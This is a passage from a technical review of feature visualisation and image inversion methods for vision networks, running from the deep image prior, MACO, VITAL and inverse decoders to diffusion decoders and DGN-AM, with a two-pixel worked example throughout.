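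The example also shows what early stopping does. Suppose the target is now an image, (2, 0.5), the natural image (2, 0) with noise in the second pixel. With a step size of 0.1, each step removes 80% of the remaining error in the first pixel and 20% in the second. After two steps the image is (1.92, 0.18), which is closer to (2, 0) than the target is. After many steps it is (2, 0.5), which includes the noise. If the noise were in the first pixel, the search would fit it right away and stopping early would not help.

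The same reasoning applies approximately to a real network. Let J be the matrix of rates at which each pixel changes with each weight, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. One step of gradient descent on the weights, with step size τ, changes the image by

$$x_{t+1}\approx x_t-\tau\,JJ^{\top}g$$

A search over pixels would use g alone. In the search over weights, the matrix JJᵀ makes some patterns fit faster than others. In the two-pixel example, it multiplies the first pixel's gradient by 4 and the second's by 1. In a convolutional network, smooth patterns tend to fit faster than fine-grained ones. Arridge and colleagues describe proofs that, for some two-layer networks, a search over weights fits natural images faster than noise.

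These results assume plain gradient descent and a network so wide that J hardly changes during the search. Ulyanov and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. With Adam, θ₁ and θ₂ in the two-pixel example would grow equally and the search would end near (1.33, 0.67), so the optimiser is also part of the prior.

### Inversions and class images

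Restoring a damaged photograph has a correct answer, so Ulyanov and colleagues could score the results. When they enlarged the 14 images in a standard test set by a factor of four, the average PSNR was 26.42 with total variation, 27.00 with the deep image prior and 28.53 with SRResNet, a network trained for the task. On this evidence, the untrained network is a better prior than total variation but a worse one than a network trained on photographs.

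"Deep Image Prior" presents its visualisation results only as pictures. It shows inversions of all eight layers of AlexNet, alongside results from Mahendran and Vedaldi's total-variation search and from an inverse network that Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained to predict images from representations. The deep image prior gave much clearer pictures than total variation. The difference was greatest at the first two fully connected layers, where total variation left mostly noise but the deep image prior's pictures were often still interpretable.

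Ulyanov and colleagues also judged their pictures more informative than those of the inverse network, which tended towards a blurry average. But they compared against an early inverse network, and Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) had already produced much sharper pictures with a later one in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*. Ulyanov and colleagues acknowledge that the later network improved the results, but left it out because they wanted to find out what a prior could do without a training set. Their experiment therefore does not show that an untrained prior gives better inversions than a trained one.

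On VGG-19 they compared the deep image prior only with total variation, and again saw an improvement. They then maximised the class outputs for black swan, goose, frog and cheeseburger. On AlexNet the deep image prior gave more natural and recognisable pictures than total variation. They also added AlexNet pictures for many more randomly chosen classes. They concede that the effect was "not as clear" on VGG-16.

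None of these comparisons has a score. Mahendran and Vedaldi had measured how closely each reconstruction matched the target representation, but Ulyanov and colleagues do not report this for their inversions, so a clearer picture could come from a better member of the pre-image or from a search that ended further from Φ₀. Ulyanov and colleagues say that the prior is not biased towards a particular training set, but it may still add something to the picture.

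Researchers have since used the method more for restoring images than for visualising features. Follow-up work listed by Ulyanov and colleagues in 2020 includes compressed sensing and reconstructing microscope images, and Arridge and colleagues were still testing new variants on CT data in 2026. The method can also be applied to a vision transformer, because the search needs only a gradient from Φ, but much of the work on visualising transformers without a trained generator has used other hand-built priors.

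### Fixing the frequencies

*Feature Visualization* introduced a simpler change of parametrisation in the same year as the deep image prior. A Fourier transform, written 𝓕, describes an image as a sum of waves. Waves of low frequency make up broad areas of light and dark, and waves of high frequency make up fine detail. The search adjusts a number z for each wave, and a fixed weight w amplifies the low frequencies:

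$$x=\mathcal F^{-1}(z\odot w)$$

The weights work like the factor 2 in the two-pixel example. Waves with a large w change quickly, so broad shapes appear before fine patterns, but the method can still reach every image. It also extends jitter by randomly shifting, rotating or rescaling the image before each step.

This works for networks like VGG but not for many newer ones. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues applied the Fourier method to all 1,000 class outputs of a vision transformer and averaged the frequencies of the resulting images. The images had far more high-frequency content than ImageNet photographs, while those made with VGG did not show this excess. The researchers suspect that the preference imposed by the weights w is too weak for very deep networks, so the fine patterns eventually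 appear.

Their own method, MACO, turns the preference into a fixed constraint. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. MACO sets every magnitude r to its average over ImageNet photographs and lets the search change only the phases φ:

$$x=\mathcal F^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}),\qquad r=\mathbb E\,|\mathcal F(x_{\text{photo}})|$$

The choice follows experiments on human vision, in which people relied more on phase than on magnitude to recognise objects. The search starts from random phases and runs for 256 steps. It needs no penalties and only two random changes to the image, a crop and added noise.

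In the two-pixel example there are only two waves, the sum x₁ + x₂ and the difference x₁ − x₂. The Fourier method doesn't help here because the unit responds only to the sum, so a search from a blank image never changes the difference and ends at (1,1) whatever the weights are. MACO does better. It fixes the sizes of the sum and the difference at their probability-weighted averages over the three natural images, which are both 0.6. Phase is then only a choice of plus or minus signs, and the highest activation comes from (0.6, 0) or (0, 0.6). Both have exactly one bright pixel, like the natural images with activation 2. This preference comes from the natural images' average magnitudes. But fixing the magnitudes also holds the activation at 0.6, so MACO cannot produce an image with activation 2.

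Fel and colleagues scored 500 class images for each of three networks: two vision transformers (ViT and FlexiViT) and ResNetV2, a deep convolutional network. They used each network's intermediate layers to measure how far each image was from real photographs of its class. For ViT, the distance was 1,097 with MACO, 1,817 with the Fourier method and 1,920 with a search over pixels. The methods differed less on FID, with scores of 242, 258 and 269 respectively. FID compares a whole set of generated images with real ones, and a lower score means a closer match.

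They also gave the pictures to six other classifiers. For ViT, these classifiers put 48% to 84% of the MACO pictures in the intended class, depending on the classifier, compared with 25% to 62% of the Fourier pictures. For ResNetV2, the ranges were 82% to 97% for MACO and 20% to 64% for Fourier.

The magnitudes explain only part of this advantage. When Fel and colleagues removed the random crop and noise on FlexiViT, MACO's FID rose from about 208 to 325, slightly worse than the 313 of a Fourier search without random changes. The average class score also rose, from about 5 to 11.7. The crop and noise make the pictures more natural, but they also keep the search away from the images that activate the unit most.

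Fixing the magnitudes can also exclude something the unit responds to. Fel and colleagues accept that an informative picture may need frequencies that natural images lack, especially if the network has learned to rely on something spurious. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) used MACO to modify existing photographs, keeping each photograph's magnitudes, and found the results slightly noisier and lower in contrast than Fourier ones. It describes MACO as "over-constrained" for that purpose.

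### Growing the image from the centre

Frequencies do not determine where objects go, and earlier class images often had parts of an object scattered across the picture. *Plug-In Inversion* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by building the image outwards from a small, low-resolution patch. After 400 steps, the algorithm enlarges the patch, adds a border of random noise around it and continues, for seven stages in all. The main shape forms early and near the centre, and later stages add detail and surroundings.

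The method has no penalties either. Besides jitter, it uses random changes of colour. For each colour channel, the algorithm multiplies the values by a random factor σ and subtracts a random amount μ:

$$\text{ColorShift}(x)=\sigma x-\mu$$

The search must find an image that gets a high class score under many such colour changes, up to 32 at once. Ghiasi and colleagues conjecture that the search can no longer raise the score through colour alone and must produce recognisable shapes. In their tests without ColorShift, a small total-variation penalty left noise and a large one caused blur. With ColorShift, the strength of the penalty hardly mattered, and they could leave it out.

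Plug-In Inversion uses settings chosen on one convolutional network, ResNet-50, for dozens of other networks. The evaluation generated one image per ImageNet class and measured how often several other classifiers assigned it to that class. For a vision transformer (ViT B-32), the average accuracy was 77.0%, compared with 35.2% for a search with the usual penalties on size and total variation. For ResMLP 36, which has neither convolutions nor the transformer's way of mixing patches, the search with penalties did slightly better, with 51.3% against 49.2%. The method works on many kinds of network without adjustment, but its colours remain unnatural.

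### Matching the activations of real images

Activation maximisation tends to fill an image with repeated patterns. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) instead run a set of real images through the network, record the distribution of activations in each channel of several layers, and search for an image whose activations have the same distributions. An image full of repeated patterns matches poorly because it has too many high activations in some channels.

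The algorithm compares two distributions by sorting. For each channel, it sorts the activations at all positions in the generated image, does the same for every real image, and averages the real images' sorted lists. The loss is the mean squared difference between the generated image's sorted list and this average, compared rank by rank. Görgün and colleagues also add jitter and, in some settings, small penalties on total variation and size.

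In the two-pixel example, the pixels are treated as one channel with two positions, and the real images are the natural images with activation 2. Both (2,0) and (0,2) give the sorted list 2, 0. A search that starts with the first pixel slightly brighter ends at (2,0), and one that starts with the second slightly brighter ends at (0,2). Each result is a natural image with the right activation, but the search never uses the formula a(x) = x₁ + x₂, which is only used to select the real images.

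Similarly, the standard class images in VITAL show what the network's layers retain about photographs of, say, a mushroom, including parts that the class output may ignore. This is because the real images are 50 random photographs with the class label, and the loss contains no term for the class score. For units inside the network, the 50 images are crops that strongly activate the unit. Görgün and colleagues also multiply each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit. This should remove a background such as grass, which often accompanies an animal's face but does not activate the unit that detects the face.

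Görgün and colleagues also tried these contribution estimates on class outputs. For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the picture showed only the cap and the colour of the spores. They think this is closer to what the network uses, but that the version with a whole mushroom is easier for people to understand.

For the main comparison, they made three images per ImageNet class with each method. One baseline was DeepInversion, which maximises the class score while matching the mean and variance of each channel to values stored in the network during training. Vision transformers do not store these values, so it cannot be used on them. The table gives the share of images that received the intended label, first from the network under study and then from CLIP.

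| Images | ResNet50, own label | ResNet50, CLIP | ViT-L-16, own label | ViT-L-16, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 25.3% | 1.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | – | – |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 99.8% | 68.2% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – | 64.8% |

VITAL's near-perfect score on the network's own labels is unsurprising, because the search makes the last layers respond as they do to real photographs of the class. Its CLIP scores are more impressive, since the search didn't use CLIP. For the vision transformer, these scores are even higher than those for real photographs, so a high score evidently doesn't require a realistic image. Plug-In Inversion also did fairly well with CLIP on ViT-L-32, a transformer with larger patches, scoring 38.5% compared with 56.0% for VITAL.

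MACO's low scores are hard to reconcile with the results of Fel and colleagues, who found that other classifiers recognised most of its images for ResNetV2. The two papers used different networks and image sizes, and size seems to have a large effect. When Görgün and colleagues made MACO images for ResNet50 at 1,024 pixels a side instead of 224, the share with the right label dropped from 29.4% to 2.1%, yet they found the larger images easier to read. Automatic scores can therefore fall even when images become more legible. Both papers also include studies with human participants.

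Görgün and colleagues studied 90 units inside ResNet50, comparing each unit's activations on synthetic images with those on the 50 real images that activated it most. Their measure is 0.5 when the two sets activate the unit about equally and lower when the real images activate it more strongly. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.26 for MACO. The Fourier and MACO images usually activated the unit less than those real images did, even though they were produced by searching for high activation.

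VITAL takes about 40 seconds to generate a class image and two to three minutes for an internal unit. MACO takes 23 to 28 seconds for a class image. Sorting discards the positions of the activations, so the loss does little to keep the parts of an object in place. Görgün and colleagues blame this for the distorted structure in their images of a Persian cat and a husky. People found complex scenes such as "ambulance" and "vacuum cleaner" hard to interpret, and on ViT-L-32 some classes, including "scorpion" and "water snake", did not clearly appear.

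## Inverse networks, trained to reconstruct the image

An inverse network is a second network, or decoder, that takes a representation as input and outputs an image. It trains on a large collection of photographs paired with their representations, and once trained it can invert a new representation without a new search for each picture. It also learns from the photographs what images usually look like, which gives it a learned prior, whereas most of the priors described so far were designed by hand.

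### Learning from pairs

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained decoders of this kind for AlexNet and for three hand-designed representations. Training pairs are easy to make. They ran each ImageNet training photograph x_i through the network under study and recorded Φ(x_i). That network's weights stay fixed, and only the decoder f, with weights w, learns:

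$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\sum_i\lVert x_i-f(\Phi(x_i);w)\rVert^2$$

This loss compares images, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi's search compares representations. Training sends no gradient through Φ, so the method also works for representations that have no usable gradient. One of the three hand-designed representations, local binary patterns (LBP), has none because it records only whether each pixel's neighbours are brighter than the pixel itself.

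The decoder turns a small grid or list of numbers into a full image using up-convolutional layers, which double the height and width of their input. Each value becomes the top-left corner of a 2 by 2 block whose other values are zero, and a convolution then fills in the gaps. For AlexNet's 1,000 class scores, the decoder begins with three fully connected layers of 4,096 units each. It rearranges the last layer's 4,096 outputs into a 4 by 4 grid with 256 channels, and five up-convolutional layers enlarge this to a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels.

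Every layer of AlexNet needs its own decoder, and training one takes between 15 and 60 passes through the data. After that, a reconstruction takes a single forward pass, about 5 milliseconds on a graphics processor. Dosovitskiy and Brox report that Mahendran and Vedaldi's search takes 6 seconds.

### Why squared error produces an average

Many photographs can share a representation, or come so close that the decoder cannot tell them apart, but the decoder returns only one image for each input. Suppose the input is φ, the decoder's output is f, and m is the average of all natural images with representation φ, weighted by their probability. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

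$$\mathbb E\big[\lVert x-f\rVert^2\mid\varphi\big]=\mathbb E\big[\lVert x-m\rVert^2\mid\varphi\big]+\lVert m-f\rVert^2$$

The cross term vanishes because the differences x − m average to zero. The first part does not depend on the decoder, and the second is zero only when f = m. A decoder with enough capacity and data therefore learns to output the average, which Dosovitskiy and Brox call the expected pre-image.

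In the two-pixel example, where the unit's activation is the whole representation, the decoder averages (2,0) and (0,2) in their proportions of two thirds and one third. Its output for an input of 2 is

$$\tfrac23(2,0)+\tfrac13(0,2)=(1.33,\;0.67)$$

This is not a natural image, but its expected squared error is 1.78, lower than the 2.67 for always outputting (2,0) or the 5.33 for always outputting (0,2). Training therefore pushes the decoder away from both natural images.

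In photographs, averaging causes blur. If a representation indicates that there is fur but not where each hair lies, the average over all possible positions is a smooth patch of colour. In a later paper, *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox illustrate this with black and white stripes. A plain grey image has half the error of the same stripes shifted by one stripe width, although the shifted stripes look far more like the original.

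The details that stay sharp in the average are those the decoder can reliably recover from the representation, and Dosovitskiy and Brox interpret the amount of blur as a measure of the layer's invariance. But the average may lie outside the pre-image. The two-pixel unit is linear, so the average of images with activation 2 also has activation 2. A deep network is not linear, so it can respond very differently to the blurred average than to the sharp images that went into it.

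### What the decoders recovered

Reconstructions from AlexNet's convolutional layers looked very similar to the photographs, with less fine detail at each successive layer. Quality dropped sharply at the first fully connected layer, but reconstructions from the fully connected layers, including the 1,000 class scores, still showed the right colours and the approximate positions of large objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures from the same layers were sharper but did not preserve these colours or positions.

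These results are compatible. The search can end at any image with roughly the right representation, natural or not, and that large set may include images in many colours. The decoder only has to choose among natural images, and within that smaller set the same representation can narrow down the colour considerably. The decoder can also use small differences in the representation that a search with an error of 10% or 20% ignores.

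A decoder can also produce correct colours that the representation does not contain. Dosovitskiy and Brox computed the hand-designed representations from greyscale versions of the photographs but trained the decoders to output colour. The decoders usually coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, but they often left people grey and sometimes produced a wrong colour. All the colour comes from the learned prior, which includes, for example, that things with the texture of grass are green.

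Dosovitskiy and Brox tested whether the colour in a reconstruction comes from AlexNet's class scores or from the inverse network's learned prior. They changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to make green and blue versions, then decoded the class scores of each. The reconstructions had the right colours. A prior that had learned only the usual colour of apples would not produce a blue one, so the class scores must carry information about the colour.

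Keeping only AlexNet's five largest class scores and setting the rest to zero before decoding spoiled the reconstruction, while removing the five largest made little difference. Most of the information about the individual image is therefore in the scores of classes to which AlexNet assigns low probability. The reconstructions show that this information is present, but not that AlexNet uses it to classify images.

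Dosovitskiy and Brox also altered the activations in other ways to test how the fully connected layers store the image. They replaced every non-zero activation with the same positive value, which kept only the pattern of active and inactive units. At the first fully connected layer, this hardly changed the reconstruction. Setting a random half of the activations to zero did much more damage, but setting the weakest half to zero did little, even when they also made the remaining activations equal. The reconstruction from this layer seems to depend much more on which units are active than on the strength of their activations.

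Some of the blur could come from a weak decoder or from a representation too small to hold the image. To check, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained autoencoders with the same architecture, updating AlexNet's weights along with the decoder's. Reconstructions from the upper layers were much better, and those from the last convolutional layer were almost perfect. The difference gives an estimate of how much AlexNet loses because it was trained to classify images rather than reconstruct them.

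### Adding feature-space and adversarial losses

*Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* keeps the single forward pass but changes what the training rewards. Its loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal L=\lambda_{feat}\sum_i\lVert C(\hat x_i)-C(x_i)\rVert^2-\lambda_{adv}\sum_i\log D(\hat x_i)+\lambda_{img}\sum_i\lVert\hat x_i-x_i\rVert^2$$

Here x̂_i is the decoder's output for photograph x_i. The first term compares the two images by their representations in a fixed network C, the comparator. Convolutional representations change little when a detail moves slightly but a lot when a texture is blurred, so this term does not favour a grey patch over slightly displaced stripes.

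The second term uses another network, the discriminator D, which is trained at the same time to tell real photographs from the decoder's outputs. D(x̂) is the probability it assigns to x̂ being real, and the decoder's loss falls as this probability rises. Training two networks against each other in this way is called adversarial training, and generative adversarial networks (GANs) rely on it. The third term is the same squared error as before.

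Dosovitskiy and Brox removed the loss terms one at a time while inverting AlexNet's first fully connected layer. Squared error alone gave the usual blurry images. Adding the adversarial term without the comparator gave sharp pictures of objects that were not in the photograph, since any realistic image that roughly matches the blurry one satisfies both terms. Without the adversarial term, the pictures were very noisy, because many unnatural images have the right representation. Without squared error, the method still worked, but training was less stable and artefacts appeared at the borders.

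They measured each method's error in two ways, as a distance between images and as a distance between representations. For both, 100% is the average distance between two different test photographs. Each cell in the table gives the image error first and the representation error second.

| Method | Last convolutional layer | First fully connected | Second fully connected | Class scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
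| Mahendran and Vedaldi's search | 71% / 19% | 80% / 19% | 82% / 16% | 84% / 9% |
| Decoder from 2015, squared error | 35% / – | 51% / – | 56% / – | 58% / – |
| Larger decoder, squared error | – | 46% / 79% | – | – |
| Larger decoder, three-part loss | 43% / 37% | 55% / 48% | 61% / 45% | 63% / 29% |

The 79% error confirms that a blurred average can match the representation poorly. The three-part loss reduces this error to 48% but raises the image error from 46% to 55%. Some increase is unsurprising, because the average minimises expected squared error. As in the comparison with HOGgle, the search matches the representation best.

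The main experiments used AlexNet's last convolutional layer as the comparator, so the decoder was trained partly on responses of the network it was meant to visualise. That does not explain all of the improvement, because a comparator with the same design, trained on videos without class labels, reduced the representation error to 57%.

Dosovitskiy and Brox also fed each reconstruction back into AlexNet, decoded the result and repeated this several times. The pictures changed little with the three-part loss but soon drifted far from the original with squared error alone.

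The decoder still returns only one image per representation. In the two-pixel example, suppose the discriminator has learned to reject everything except the three natural images. If the comparator computes the same sum as the unit, only (2,0) and (0,2) remain, and the squared-error term is lower for (2,0). The decoder now returns (2,0), a natural image with the right activation, but its output doesn't show that (0,2) is also a solution.

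Feeding random noise into the decoder as an extra input does not fix this, because the loss does not reward different outputs for the same representation. The training data add to the difficulty, since they usually contain only one photograph for each representation. Dosovitskiy and Brox left the problem open.

### Sampling with an invertible network

The alternative is to learn the whole distribution of images for a given representation and sample from it. In the two-pixel example, a perfect sampler given an input of 2 would return (2,0) about two times in three and (0,2) otherwise. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, built a sampler for real networks in two stages.

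They first trained an autoencoder on photographs, without using the network under study. Its encoder E compresses an image x into a short code e = E(x), and its decoder D turns the code back into an image. In their experiments with faces and animals, the code had 128 numbers. It describes the whole image, including information that Φ discards.

The second stage separates what Φ retains from what it discards. It uses an invertible network t, whose every step has an exact inverse. Given the representation, t converts the code into a list v of the same length, and its inverse converts v back:

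$$v=t\big(e\mid\Phi(x)\big),\qquad e=t^{-1}\big(v\mid\Phi(x)\big)$$

Training makes v look like random draws from a standard normal distribution, whatever the representation. If it succeeds, v holds only information that Φ(x) does not supply. The loss for one image, up to a constant, is

$$\tfrac12\lVert t(e\mid\Phi(x))\rVert^2-\log\left|\det\frac{\partial t(e\mid\Phi(x))}{\partial e}\right|$$

The first term pulls v towards zero, but on its own it would let t map every code to a single point. The second term prevents this because it grows as t shrinks the space around a code. Together they are the negative log-probability of the code given the representation, so minimising them fits the full distribution rather than only its average.

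To visualise a representation Φ₀, one draws a random v, computes e = t⁻¹(v | Φ₀) and decodes e with D. A different v gives another image for the same representation. The autoencoder needs training only once for a given kind of image, but each layer or network under study needs its own t. Using the same D for every layer makes comparisons between them fairer.

Rombach and colleagues compared their samples for AlexNet with those of Dosovitskiy and Brox's later decoder, using photographs of carnivorous animals. At the last convolutional layer, the FID was 23.6 for their method and 25.2 for the decoder. The gap widened with depth, to 26.4 against 36.1 at the class scores and 27.4 against 352.6 at the network's final output, where the decoder failed completely.

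These FID scores do not measure whether each sample has the intended representation. The short code also limits what the pictures can reveal. An image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 colour values, and D has to use what it learned in training to fill in whatever the 128 numbers leave out.

Separating v from the representation also lets researchers change one and keep the other. Rombach and colleagues altered a photograph of a Siamese cat almost invisibly, so that a ResNet-101 classifier labelled it a mountain lion. They computed v from the original photograph and combined it with the representation of the altered one. The decoded pictures differed from the original only because of the attack's changes to the representation. From layer to layer, they shifted from the cat towards a mountain lion.

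### Diffusion decoders

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise step by step. In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) turned one into a decoder, the Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Model (RCDM). During training the model receives a noisy copy of a photograph together with the photograph's representation, and learns to predict the noise ε:

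$$\min_\omega\;\mathbb E\,\lVert h_\omega(x+\varepsilon,\Phi(x))-\varepsilon\rVert^2$$

The loss is again squared error, and predicting the noise amounts to predicting an average clean image, but the average now covers only images that fit both the representation and the noisy copy. Suppose that in the two-pixel example the representation is 2, the noisy copy is (1.8, 0.3) and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The image (0, 2) is then so unlikely that the average is practically (2, 0).

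Generation starts from pure noise, where the average of the possible images is still a blur. Each step removes a little noise, which leaves fewer possible images, until the process settles on one. Different starting noise leads to different images.

Bordes and colleagues trained RCDM on ImageNet without labels, mostly for ResNet-50 networks whose representation is a list of 2,048 numbers. To check whether each sample had the intended representation, they fed it back into the network and ranked 50,000 validation photographs by how close their representations were to the sample's. A rank of 1 means that the photograph that supplied the original representation was the closest. The mean rank was 1.00 for a network trained with DINO, 1.16 for one trained with SimCLR, another method that uses no labels, and 5.65 for one trained on labels.

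A rank of 1 means that a sample is closer to its source than to any other photograph in the collection, but it doesn't measure how close. The result for the network trained with labels may mean that its representations of similar photographs lie closer together, or that RCDM reproduces its representations less accurately. In either case, it is less certain that the network's samples show the representations they were generated from.

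Researchers usually assume that a representation contains whatever its samples share and lacks whatever varies between them. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) applied this reasoning to RCDM samples from I-JEPA, which learns by predicting the representations of hidden parts of an image. The decoder received the encoder's output averaged over all patches. Averaging can discard information about position, so an object's position may vary between samples even if the encoder had preserved it.

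### Decoders for DINO, CLIP and SigLIP

Recent vision transformers output a separate list of numbers for each image patch, and together these lists can contain as many numbers as the image. A CLIP network that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels typically produces a 14 by 14 grid of lists, each with 768 numbers. The total is 150,528, the same as the number of colour values in the image, so if a decoder cannot recover the image, the cause is not that the output is too small.

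In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on such representations to interpret the encoders. They used plain squared error, as Dosovitskiy and Brox had in 2015, and 115,000 photographs of everyday scenes from COCO. They mainly compared SigLIP, a variant of CLIP that learns only to match images with text, with SigLIP2. SigLIP2 has the same architecture but also learns to write captions, fill in hidden parts of images and produce consistent outputs for different views of the same image.

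Allakhverdov and colleagues scored each reconstruction by passing it and the original through a separate CLIP or SigLIP2 network and measuring how similar the two outputs were. SigLIP2's reconstructions scored significantly higher than SigLIP's at all four image sizes and with both scoring networks (p < 0.01). The researchers conclude that training on image-based tasks preserves more of the image. The comparison can't show which of the added tasks is responsible. The tasks are also not quite the only difference, because SigLIP2 trained on text in many languages and SigLIP only on English.

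They also used the decoder to study how SigLIP2 stores colour. From 1,024 photographs and copies with the red and blue channels swapped, they computed a single matrix Q that turns the list for each patch in the original into the corresponding list in the copy as closely as possible. They required Q to be orthogonal, so it can rotate or reflect a list but not stretch it. They then applied Q to the representations of new photographs and decoded the results. The pictures were nearly identical to reconstructions of photographs whose colours they had swapped directly, although the decoder had not trained on swapped pairs. Most edits to a representation have no such direct reconstruction to check against.

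A second group of decoders generates images. Image generators often run a diffusion model on a compressed version of the image and then decode the result. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the compressed version with the output of a frozen encoder such as DINOv2 or SigLIP2. The decoder is a vision transformer, trained with a loss close to the three-part loss of 2016. This loss combines the absolute difference between pixels, a distance in the feature space of another network and an adversarial term.

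Zheng and colleagues report rFID, the FID between the reconstructions and the original ImageNet photographs. They compare their decoders with SD-VAE, an autoencoder widely used for image generation. The last column gives the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on each representation.

| Encoder | rFID (lower is better) | Linear classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.16 | 68.0% |
| DINOv2 | 0.49 | 84.5% |
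| SigLIP2 | 0.53 | 79.1% |
| SD-VAE | 0.62 | 8.0% |

MAE is trained to fill in hidden parts of images, so its lead in reconstruction is expected. The DINOv2 result is more surprising, because many researchers had assumed that an encoder trained to capture what an image shows would discard low-level detail. But the DINOv2 representation has 196,608 numbers, while SD-VAE compresses a 256 by 256 pixel image into 4,096.

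These scores are also weaker evidence about the encoder than they seem, because a decoder can get a low rFID by adding plausible texture that differs from the original. rFID also depends on the decoder's size. Zheng and colleagues improved it from 0.58 to 0.49 by using a larger decoder with the same frozen DINOv2 encoder. A decoder trained with squared error gives blurrier pictures but is less likely to add false detail, which is an advantage for interpretation.

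Work on these decoders has continued in 2026, again mainly for generation. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) combines the outputs of an encoder's last several layers, which gives better reconstructions than the final layer alone. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) tests combinations of up to 23 layers of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Besides rFID, it uses measures such as PSNR that compare each reconstruction with the original photograph, so its evaluation is more useful for judging what the encoder retains. When layers are combined, however, a good reconstruction shows that the detail survives somewhere in the encoder but not which layers hold it.

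### Codes that match no photograph

An inverse network needs a complete representation as its input. In inversion, this representation comes from a photograph, but someone who wants to know what a single unit responds to has no values for the thousands of other units in its layer.

The simplest way to visualise a single unit with the decoder is to give that unit a positive value and set the rest to zero. Dosovitskiy and Brox tried this for units in AlexNet's fully connected layers. The pictures for class outputs, such as "school bus" and "bell pepper", were the easiest to interpret. They looked more like an average of all the class's images than the stereotypical member the researchers had expected, and for some classes they were hard to make out. A photograph is unlikely to produce a representation with only one active unit, so the decoder had not been trained on such inputs.

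The two-pixel example shows why the output is then arbitrary. The training pairs contain only the activations 0 and 2, for which the best outputs are (0,0) and (1.33, 0.67). A decoder that continues in a straight line outputs (2.67, 1.33) for an activation of 4, and the first pixel exceeds the maximum of 2. Another decoder might level off and output (1.33, 0.67) again. Both have the lowest possible training error, and no natural image has an activation of 4, so the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

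An inverse network can produce a plausible picture from a code that isn't sensible. Dosovitskiy and Brox also generated whole representations by drawing each activation independently from the values it takes on real photographs. The images decoded from the last convolutional layer looked like abstract art, but those from the fully connected layers looked somewhat realistic. The decoder's prior imposed a natural appearance on combinations of activations that no photograph had produced.

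Bordes and colleagues edited a real representation instead. They started from a photograph of a dog wearing clothes and found the entries most often active in similar photographs, nearly all of which showed dogs without clothes. After they set those entries to zero, RCDM generated various clothes and no dog. This suggests that separate entries represented the dog and the clothes. The edited representation is still unlike any in the training data, and, unlike the colour swap, this edit has no photograph to compare the result with.

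Allakhverdov and colleagues warn that edited representations can fall in regions their training data hardly cover and produce implausible images. Zheng and colleagues face the same problem whenever their diffusion model generates a representation that is slightly off. They add random noise to the representations while training the decoder. This improved the FID of generated images from 4.81 to 4.28 but worsened the FID of reconstructions (rFID) from 0.49 to 0.57, because the noise also hides fine detail.

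To visualise a single unit, it is better to use the inverse network as a generator, adjusting the whole code until the decoded image strongly activates that unit. Training a decoder on the unit's activation alone would remove the need to invent the rest of the code, but its output would be the average of all photographs with that activation, which for most units would be little more than a blur.

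## Plug-and-play generative priors, searching a trained generator

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) uses an inverse network to visualise single units. Its method, deep generator network activation maximisation (DGN-AM), searches for an input from which the inverse network generates an image that strongly activates the chosen unit.

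In this role the inverse network is a generator, written G, and its input is a code h. The search looks for

$$h^*=\arg\max_h\;a(G(h)),\qquad x^*=G(h^*)$$

The search changes only the code and keeps the weights of both networks fixed. The deep image prior instead keeps a random input fixed and changes the weights of an untrained network.

The unit can belong to any differentiable network that takes an image as input, not only the one G learned to invert. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016), which extends DGN-AM, is named after this property. A researcher can train the generator once and then attach an animal classifier, a scene classifier or a captioning network without further training. They can also keep the network under study and swap in a better generator.

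### How the generator restricts the search

As in the deep image prior, each step of the search multiplies the gradient with respect to the pixels by a matrix JJᵀ. Here J contains the rates at which each pixel changes with each entry of the code, and the generator that determines these rates was trained on photographs. The code in DGN-AM has 4,096 entries, far fewer than the image has colour values, so a small step from any given image can go in at most 4,096 independent directions. Changing one entry may alter the shape or colour of a whole object, so distant pixels change together.

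In the two-pixel example, a generator confined to the three natural images can return (2,0) or (0,2) for an activation of 2, but never (1,1). A gradient search needs a generator whose output changes gradually, such as

$$G(h)=\big(\max(0,h),\;\max(0,-h)\big),\qquad -2\le h\le 2$$

The codes 0, 2 and −2 give the three natural images, and the codes in between give dimmer versions of the images with one bright pixel. The unit's activation is |h|. A search that starts at h = 0.1 ends at the image (2,0), and one that starts at h = −0.1 ends at (0,2).

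Activation maximisation over the pixels ended at (2,2), with an activation of 4. The search over codes stops at 2 and returns a natural image, but it does not show that brightening both pixels would activate the unit more. Without the limit on h, the search would continue to (3,0) and beyond, where the first pixel is brighter than in any natural image.

### The DGN-AM algorithm

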